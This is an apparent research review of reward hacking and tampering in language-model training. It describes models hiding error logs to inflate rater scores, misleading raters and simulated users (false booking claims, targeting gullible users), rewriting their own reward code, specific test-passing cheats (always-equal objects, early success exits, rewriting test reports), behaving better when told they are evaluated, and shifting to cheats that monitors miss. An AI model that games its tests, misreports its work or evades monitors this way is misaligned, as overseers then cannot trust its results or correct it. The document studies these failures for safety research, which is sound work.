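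Feedback could also make tampering too rare for a policy to discover. If training against visible attempts reduced the frequency of a successful hidden attempt from one in a million to one in a billion, the chance that a million samples include one would fall from 63% to 0.1%. But if the policy finds one and is rewarded for it, the lower frequency gives little further protection. Raising the frequency to one half would require a KL divergence from the starting policy of 9.7 nats instead of 6.2.

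## Raters who are misled or influenced by the model

A policy can mislead human raters, which it could not do to the gold models in the overoptimisation experiments. Raters usually see an answer or a log instead of everything the policy did, and they may have only a few minutes to judge it. The policy can then earn reward by affecting what they believe.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

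Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed RLHF with raters who have a limited view. A policy produces a sequence of states s, such as everything that happens on a computer during a task. The rater sees only an observation o(s), such as a log, and forms a belief B(s′|o) about which sequences might lie behind it. The rater then scores the log by the average true value G of those possible sequences:

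G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o(s))·G(s′).

Choices between two logs follow the Bradley–Terry model with these scores. If each sequence always produces the same log, a standard reward model with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant that doesn't affect the policy. Training therefore favours the policy that looks best to raters, much as the human simulator gives the answers people would believe. More comparisons only make the reward model match the raters' mistaken scores more closely.

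In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also discard error messages by adding a few characters to its command, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points because the user dislikes the concealment. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. When the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have never tried installing CUDA or to have tried, failed and hidden the error.

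| What the agent does | True average value | Average value according to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure leaves a total of −4. A silent log is worth 1 if the agent stopped and −5 if it hid a failure, so the rater scores it −2, and the agent gets more reward by hiding its failures. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) states that, in general, a worse policy can look best only if the rater's errors favour it by enough to offset its lower true value. Here, hiding errors lowers the true value to the user by 0.5 points on average, and the rater overestimates the result by 1.5.

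More suspicious raters would remove this incentive. With these numbers, the agent does better by logging its errors once raters believe that more than five in six silent logs hide a failure. But suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should install only the drivers, for a value of 1. A rater who attributes 90% of silent logs to hidden failures would score that choice −4.4. The agent then gets the most reward by attempting the CUDA installation and logging any errors, because the rater can see that no failure was hidden, even though the true value of this choice averages −2.5.

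Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that when raters have a limited view and RLHF selects a policy worse than the truly best one, that policy must show at least one of these failures. Deceptive inflation doesn't require intent to deceive.

Discarding error messages is close to the border between gaming and tampering. The log is part of the reward channel, and the command stops it from recording failures. By Everitt and colleagues' test, this is tampering if the designer expected the log to record those failures. However, programmers often discard error messages for harmless reasons, so even a rater who saw the command might not object.

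### When the problem disappears

The problem disappears if raters see everything that affects the reward. In theory, it also disappears if they know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly about the consequences, because they could then work out the policy's average value without reading any logs. Lang and colleagues consider this second condition unrealistic.

Developers could instead accept that raters have a limited view and correct for it. If they know what raters believe when they see each log, they can look for true values that would explain the raters' choices. Let B be the matrix that turns true values into the raters' scores. If B·D = 0, adding D to the true values doesn't change any of the raters' choices. So the feedback determines the true values, up to a constant, only if no nonzero D with B·D = 0 could come from a reward function on states.

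The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so raters' comparisons can determine only the average value of those two outcomes. A reward function could fit all the feedback while placing an enormous value on success with errors discarded and a correspondingly low value on success with errors logged. In a similar example about installing another package, raters' choices do identify the true values.

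Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. Correcting for the raters' beliefs produced the right policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. They also proved that if the feedback identifies the true values, small mistakes about what raters believe cause only small errors. But developers would have to estimate those beliefs, which differ from person to person.

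*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler correction, which is to limit the reward model's training inputs to what the raters saw. It is meant for cases in which the reward model is no better than the raters at interpreting those inputs. In the CUDA example, a reward model trained on the full record learns to score hidden failures higher than visible ones. Training it on only the log prevents this, because the log doesn't show the hidden failures.

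### An experiment with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models better at misleading people. In the first task, a model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The team compared how people judged the outputs of two seven-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF.

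For the story questions, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other on general preferences from a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programming problems, a program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because human raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The raters were 35 freelancers with experience in reading and question answering, and ten students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each question about a story, which they could read, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They were paid more for correct judgements.

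| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

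Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In one of them, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

On the story questions, the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote, while the original model's incorrect programs usually failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

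### How far the experiment represents ordinary training

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and disagreed. During training on the story questions, the reward model was never given the story, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The policy was given only the first few hundred words. The critics used GPT-4o to check these extracts, and it classified about 88% as not containing enough information to answer the question. When a policy lacks the information to find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, the policy can improve its reward only by sounding convincing.

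Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy model and a different prompt, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose to over 70%, where guessing would give 50%. They did not repeat the human study.

They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their own checks complicates this. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the new prompt, accuracy stayed close to chance, and they no longer saw reward hacking. They defined reward hacking as training reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition doesn't cover a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, which is close to the pattern Wen and colleagues worried about.

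*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many companies also have to cut long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check long documents. This is a reasonable model of some human supervision, but the team's published paper didn't describe it. The experiment still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy a grader that can't check the facts. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the grader can check the facts.

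The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which could have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Training on users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in production systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. A well-known case is the 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering.

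Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had studied this risk earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024). The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on the ratings.

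The experiments used four environments. In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it. In political conversations, it learned to agree with users' views, however extreme. In a booking task, the booking tool failed but users couldn't see this, and the model learned to tell them it had booked their tickets. In the last environment, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and later gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.

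These behaviours differ in how close they are to tampering. Encouraging somebody who already wants encouragement is gaming. Lying about a booking misleads the rater about the facts. In the last environment, the model changes what users do and how they feel, which changes how they rate the conversation. That is tampering with the rater, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge the environment was unrealistic.

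Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful advice. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving well with almost everyone else. Ratings from the other 98% didn't prevent this, because the model could satisfy both groups by treating them differently. More ratings from the majority would mostly teach the model how to behave with that group.

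One of the two remedies the team tried was mixing existing safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, with four ways of deciding what to remove. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version worked best everywhere. In the therapy and political conversations, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter let through. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such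 bad weather. Users and automatic judges would find this harder to notice.

The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, so the results don't show how often such problems would arise in ordinary products. Paid raters should also be harder to target, since a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

Some of these ratings would change if users gave them later. For example, someone who is happy with a chatbot's flight booking may feel differently after finding a problem with it at the airport. *RLHS* (2025) addresses users' wrong predictions about what will happen after a conversation. It treats these as a separate problem from users not seeing everything during the conversation.

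### Comparisons that reinforce a hidden bias

Raters can also distort a reward model without making any mistakes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that developers usually ask raters to compare the model's own answers, and that each comparison records which answer is better but not why. If the better answers also tend to contain some bias, raters who choose them for their quality will teach the reward model to favour the bias too.

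To demonstrate this, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B to link answer quality with a harmless bias. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. The team then generated four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst.

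In 41% of pairs, the winning answer mentioned AI and the losing one did not, while the reverse was true in only 0.12%. For human raters who followed the same procedure, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of similar pairs.

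On test prompts, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100% after reinforcement learning. Selecting the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. The team got similar results with nine more worrying biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and self-preservation.

The effect depended heavily on how strongly quality was linked to bias. Selecting the best of 16 answers raised the share of biased ones from 11% to 33% when they were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when the two kinds were about equally good. The biased comparisons also affected models without this link. In one, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21%.

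Hahm and colleagues tried several remedies:

- They used four outside reward models that preferred answers without the word "AI" when the content was similar. Selecting the highest-scoring answers still amplified the bias, because the biased answers were better.
- They tried three reward-modelling methods designed to resist reward hacking. Two of them limited biased answers to 59% and 67%, but the resulting policies beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. The third exceeded 90%, with the bias in essentially every answer.
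- They repeated the feedback process for five rounds. By the fifth, the bias grew much more slowly, because both answers in many of the new pairs contained it and the comparisons no longer favoured it. Quality also improved more slowly.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because quality and bias would be linked in those too. Comparisons between answers that differ only in the bias would provide the missing information, but the developers would first have to know which bias to look for.

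Despite the name, this isn't reward tampering in the strict sense, because the policy earns reward by giving good answers, and those answers reach the raters as the developers intended. Hahm and colleagues make a similar distinction because the distorted reward function reinforces an unwanted behaviour instead of maximising reward. It would be much closer to tampering if a model deliberately gave poor answers whenever it left out the bias, in order to influence its own reward model. In these experiments, the researchers trained the link between quality and bias into the model. It is not known whether ordinary training ever produces a link strong enough to matter.

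### Better-informed raters

If raters reward bad work because they lack information, giving them more information should help. The repeated story experiment supports this, although it doesn't separate the benefit of informing the grader from the benefit of informing the policy.

Giving people all the information may not help if they don't have time to read it or can't understand it. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters and little-known scientific and technological developments as topics. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

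Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was true, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, though these groups still got about a third of the answers wrong.

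Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not statistically significant. These results matter because developers increasingly use AI judges to produce rewards.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested debate during training, when a model can learn its judge's weaknesses. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read the solution and decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a copy of the model being trained also wrote a critique, and was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

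Without the critic, reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an automatic checker supplied the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and perfect feedback. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

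The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its critiques became very long and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this. Carro and colleagues' debaters had not been trained against their human judges, so people might do worse against debaters with that training.

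Assistance can also mislead raters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a question that all three unassisted raters answered correctly but two of the three assisted raters got wrong. On another question, an AI assistant split the problem into smaller ones and filled in answers that all supported the same wrong conclusion with 100% confidence. These examples come from a ranking of items by how much assistance changed raters' answers, so they are not typical. The risk may be greatest on the cases that most need human judgement. In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the statements on which an AI was less confident, and they were more accurate than the AI on those statements.

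It is also unclear how long assistance will remain effective as systems become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the system under oversight became stronger.

A critic also can't expose a problem if it isn't shown the evidence. In the mathematics experiment, the critic read only the problem and the visible solution, which was enough to find many calculation errors. To catch the failed CUDA installation, it would need to see the agent's commands as well as the log.

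## Experiments that tried to train reward tampering away

A model that can rewrite its own reward code can get a high reward without having to mislead a rater. In *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, Carson Denison's team at Anthropic gave a language model access to its reward code and tested whether training could stop the model from tampering with it.

### From flattery to the reward code

The team trained the model on a curriculum, a series of environments that each rewarded some form of cheating. In the earliest, the model earned reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. The final environment gave it a version of its own code, including the function that computed its reward. The team tested the model there but never trained it there, so any tampering had to come from what it had learned earlier.

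The model trained on the curriculum changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 137 per 100,000. In seven of those trials it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful, without the curriculum, made no attempt in 100,000 trials. Zero attempts would be unlikely if its true rate were above about 3 per 100,000, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The tampering rate would probably have risen above one in 730 if the final environment had been part of training. A thousand attempts would have had about a 75% chance of including at least one case of tampering, which training would then have reinforced. The model without the curriculum might never have discovered that tampering was possible.

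The 45 cases also differ a lot in how worrying they are. The reward function in the test returned −10 whatever the model did. In many of the published transcripts, the model treated this as a bug and tried to fix it, sometimes telling the user what it had changed. In others, it was clearly trying to get more reward. In one, it set the reward to 15 for every action, wrote that it could now do anything it liked, and produced several lines of nonsense. All these edits interfered with the reward channel, but an attempted repair that the model discloses is much less worrying, because a user who reads about it can object.

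### What retraining removed

Anthropic tried two remedies. The first added ordinary safety training to the curriculum, using a reward model that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not significantly change the rate of tampering. The test could have missed a modest benefit, since chance alone would typically move a count of 45 cases by about seven in either direction. But standard feedback did not eliminate tampering in this setting.

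The second remedy trained the model only to stop flattering users. This substantially reduced both tampering and attempts to hide it, whether or not the curriculum had included the safety training. Tampering is much rarer than flattery, and raters might never see it, so this is some of the best evidence that feedback on misconduct they can easily see can also reduce tampering.

A developer who checked only for flattery would have concluded that the retraining had worked, but the retrained model still tampered significantly more often than the model that had skipped the curriculum.

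The experiment was artificial in several ways. The team deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a scratchpad where it could plan without oversight. They made no claim about how often the models of the time would tamper in realistic conditions. They expected models to become more aware of their situation, and later measurements of reward-seeking in OpenAI's models suggest that at least some now think about their graders without prompting. Telling the model that it was in training therefore seems less artificial now than it did in 2024, but we still can't infer from the study's rates how often a current model would tamper.

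### Hacks learned in real coding tasks

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used coding environments from the company's own model training. They taught a model ways to cheat, either through its instructions or by training it on invented documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked.

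Three of the cheats show that gaming and tampering can be hard to tell apart in code. One returns an object that evaluates as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. This is closer to gaming, because it leaves the grader's files alone. Another ends the program with a success code before the tests have run. A third adds a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed", which is clearly tampering because it rewrites the grader's result.

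Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with coding, which researchers call emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, a setting that offers more opportunities to tamper.

More varied safety training was effective, and so was inoculation prompting, in which the developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. A model that is rewarded for cheating against instructions may learn that it is the sort of system that does bad things. Permission weakens that inference, because cheating is then little evidence of the model's character.

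Inoculation therefore deals with the consequences of cheating, but the model still learns to cheat, and a vulnerable grader remains vulnerable. It may still be useful to a developer who can't find every flaw in a grader, because it could keep a model that learns to tamper with tests from also committing sabotage elsewhere.

### A replication with open models

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using models and tools that anyone can download. They trained two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion, on difficult programming problems with the three cheats available. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as correct formatting.

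In one version, the instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the instructions didn't mention cheating, but the model had trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the cheats. A configuration mistake produced a third version that combined the two. The misalignment figures below come from the runs the team reported in detail. The overall score averages several tests, including one for whether the model will frame a colleague.

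| How models learned about the cheats | Which models learned to cheat | Overall misalignment | Highest rate of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that forbade them | All four, in most runs | 4.0–6.4% | 27% |
| Invented documents | Both Olmo models, neither gpt-oss model | 5.7–12.8% | 65% |
| Both | All four | 2.3–14.8% | 71% |

The replication confirms that models readily learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded. Telling them not to cheat didn't prevent it, because the reward for passing the tests outweighed the instruction. But the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. It came mostly from one or two tests, and for the largest gpt-oss model, overall misalignment fell significantly in the combined version. Golechha and colleagues also found that the invented documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of the four models more misaligned, which had not happened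 in the original study. Some of the misbehaviour in their runs may therefore have come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

Their test of inoculation prompting was less encouraging than the original. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model six times, with instructions ranging from a request to cheat to a request not to. It learned to cheat every time, soonest when asked to and latest when asked not to. It framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often with the inoculation prompts, the opposite of the method's intended effect. However, each instruction was tested in only one run, and all six runs used a KL penalty that the team later suspected of reducing misalignment. The result is too weak to overturn the original finding, but it is a reason not to assume that inoculation works on every model.

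In a few comparisons, models trained with a higher KL penalty still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may therefore have kept the reasoning looking honest without stopping the cheating, but the team did not run enough repetitions to be confident of this.

The researchers also checked whether the misalignment tests were reliable. Telling a badly misaligned model that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically did. The samples were small, but if the effect is real, a model could pass a test of its safety training because it recognises that it is being tested.

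### More training on the same flawed reward

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether a model that cheats early in training stops cheating as it gets better at the task. They used text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017. Each environment discussed here has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

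In Boat Race, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present, but the designers want it to avoid that tile even when the supervisor is absent. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces the ones that do better than the others.

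Before training, the models did badly on both observed reward and the hidden score, without the gap between them that appeared after training. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile. Their hidden score was close to zero, while completing laps would have earned about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. Training had made it better at what the designers wanted, but it still took the forbidden shortcut.

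Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts, telling the model to explore, letting it see more of its own history, and rewarding more random behaviour. The models still settled on the same exploits, or stopped producing coherent text when there was too much randomness. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the exploits to the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid goes straight to the nearest reward and never tries the intended behaviour, so training has nothing better to reinforce.

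That explanation is plausible, but the rewards may be a bigger part of the problem. In a separate test without this training, a larger model completed laps in Boat Race and earned an observed reward of 24, barely more than the 22 that the trained models got from going back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns a higher observed reward than good behaviour when nobody is watching. More exploration would not help much when good behaviour earns barely more reward than bad behaviour, or earns less.

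The study is therefore good evidence that more optimisation will not repair a flawed reward, but it did not test human feedback. Telling one untrained model to complete laps raised its hidden score in Boat Race from −9 to 22, which suggests that telling a model what its designers intend can help even when more optimisation does not.

In one of the environments, Tomato Watering, an agent can tamper with its own observations so that every plant looks watered. GPT-5-mini received an observed reward of about 13 there and a hidden score of about 3. But Çağatan and Zhao did not train any models in this environment, so their training results concern gaming.

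The researchers also found that a model can get a good hidden score by accident. In another environment, a model never resisted being switched off, which looked like the behaviour that designers want, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect.

### When training does remove tampering

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, ordinary training did appear to remove a tendency to tamper. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained each model on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a Claude that pursues reward and often cheats to get it, and the other described a Claude that never cheats for it. Neither set contained examples of cheating for the model to copy.

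The documents still changed what the models did. On a varied set of tasks, the largest model cheated 4.7% of the time before reading them, 9.1% after reading that Claude cheats and 3.5% after reading that it doesn't. The team also gave a smaller model simple programming problems and the code that would grade its answers. A flaw in that code let a submitted program replace the test function, which would be tampering. After reading the documents about a cheating Claude and getting some training in formatting, the model attempted this in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. A model that had read neither set of documents attempted it in 0.02% of cases, and none of the other models succeeded.

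The team then applied more realistic training, which either had the models imitate good conversations or rewarded them for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Every version reduced test overwriting to zero or to a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. This looks like the opposite of what happened in the curriculum experiment, where similar safety training made no significant difference.

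The most likely explanation is that the two groups of models acquired the tendency to tamper in different ways. The curriculum kept rewarding dishonesty while the safety training discouraged it. Hu and colleagues' models had learned about cheating only from text, and nothing in their later training rewarded tampering. If so, ordinary feedback can remove a tendency learned from text but has difficulty removing one that other parts of training reinforce. However, the experiments used different models and tasks, and the rates of overwriting were very low from the start.

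Some effects of the documents also survived. Many of the trained models remained slightly more likely to cheat in subtle ways or flatter users. Hu and colleagues then took models that had been trained to be helpful and rarely showed any interest in reward, and trained them in an environment that encouraged cheating. All of them cheated more, but those that had read about a cheating Claude became much more focused on reward. The helpfulness training had suppressed the behaviour without removing everything the documents had taught.

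The documents about an honest Claude also had a side effect. After reading them, the largest model cheated less but reasoned about reward more often, in 2.2% of cases instead of 0.5%. The team thinks this happened because some of the documents stated that the best way to maximise reward was to follow the user's intentions. A model that accepts this reasoning will follow those intentions only when doing so maximises reward.

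### Variety against volume

The reasons training gives a model seem to matter at least as much as the number of examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of stopping Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime in fictional scenarios. These scenarios don't involve tampering, but they raise the same question of whether good behaviour extends beyond the training examples.

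The team first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces similar temptations and resists them. This had surprisingly little effect. They then produced examples in which the AI also explained its values and its reasons for refusing, which worked much better. Finally, they tried examples in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. In these, the AI has no tools and faces no temptation itself.

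| Training examples | Approximate size | Rate of misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting and explaining why | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Resisting and explaining why, larger set | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | 3 million tokens | 19% |

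Almost tripling the set of explained refusals cut misconduct from about 3% to 1%. Training on the advice achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Before training, the team had Claude rewrite each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, most of the benefit disappeared, as the last row shows.

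These results also affect how to interpret Leike's report of near-zero blackmail rates. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its low rate through training on scenarios like those in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The training had mostly improved the test result rather than the model's general behavior, and it had made the remaining misbehavior harder to detect.

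The team concluded that the original safety training failed to prevent blackmail because it consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools and so didn't teach the model how to behave as an agent. The model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about misbehaving AIs. In one test scenario, it behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct was tied to the Claude character. This diagnosis fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that safety training in chat did not carry over to agents.

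To test variety more directly, the team added more varied instructions and tool descriptions to their usual safety conversations. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were useless for all of them. Misconduct in the test scenarios fell faster than with the plain conversations, though the effect was small. This is the study's cleanest comparison of variety, because in the other comparison the advice and the refusals differed in quality and subject as well as form. The large gains in the table are better evidence that explaining the reasons behind good behaviour helps than that variety does.

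Documents can supply those reasons too. Training on a large set of texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, although that training rewarded harmlessness and so did not work against what the model had learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Examples of good behaviour fit more than one rule, and the documents a model has already been trained on can influence which rule it learns.

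Variety may have a similar effect on bad behaviour. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models could memorise three cheats, and that a wider range would push a model towards a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, developers who add many new coding environments without securing the graders could teach tampering more thoroughly than honesty.

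Researchers at Anthropic disagree about how far the effects of alignment training carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, was more pessimistic. The team thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

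Both can be right. Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks already measure, so their agents could see whether a method worked and try again. Lindsey wrote about newer and more capable models, some of which had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes it harder to check what it learned in training. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with smaller and older models, and say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale.

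Kutasov and colleagues write that they neither claim nor believe that their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat in environments that encourage it. For reward tampering, this is the most important limit of their work. Nothing in their experiments rewarded blackmail, so no reward worked against the good examples. When a coding model can edit its tests, every edit that earns reward reinforces tampering. Varied training that includes the reasons for good behavior seems more useful than more examples of the same kind, and it should include agents with access to their own graders. But none of these experiments measured whether such training could keep tampering rare while the environment continued to reward it.

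## Experiments that penalise detected cheating

A developer who can't close every loophole in a training environment can try to discourage cheating by penalising it when it is detected. A monitor, which may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another AI model, examines each attempt during training. If it flags the attempt as cheating, the developer cuts the reward before the training algorithm uses it. This directly lowers the reward for cheating, whereas ordinary safety training leaves that reward in place and tries to counteract its effect. How well the penalty works depends on what cheating the monitor misses.

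### How a penalty can redirect cheating

Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 when its program passes the tests, and its honest attempts pass 30% of the time. It can also cheat by deleting or weakening tests, which always produces a pass. A monitor catches 90% of deletions but only 10% of weakened tests, and never flags honest work. Flagged attempts earn nothing. The average reward is then 0.3 for honest work, 0.1 for deleting tests and 0.9 for weakening them.

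The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each behaviour's initial frequency by e^(r/β), shows where training would lead. With β = 0.1 and some invented starting frequencies, it gives:

| | Before training | After training, no penalty | After training, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Deletes tests | 5% | 82% | 0.1% |
| Weakens tests | 1% | 16% | 81% |
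| Share of attempts the monitor flags | 5% | 76% | 8% |

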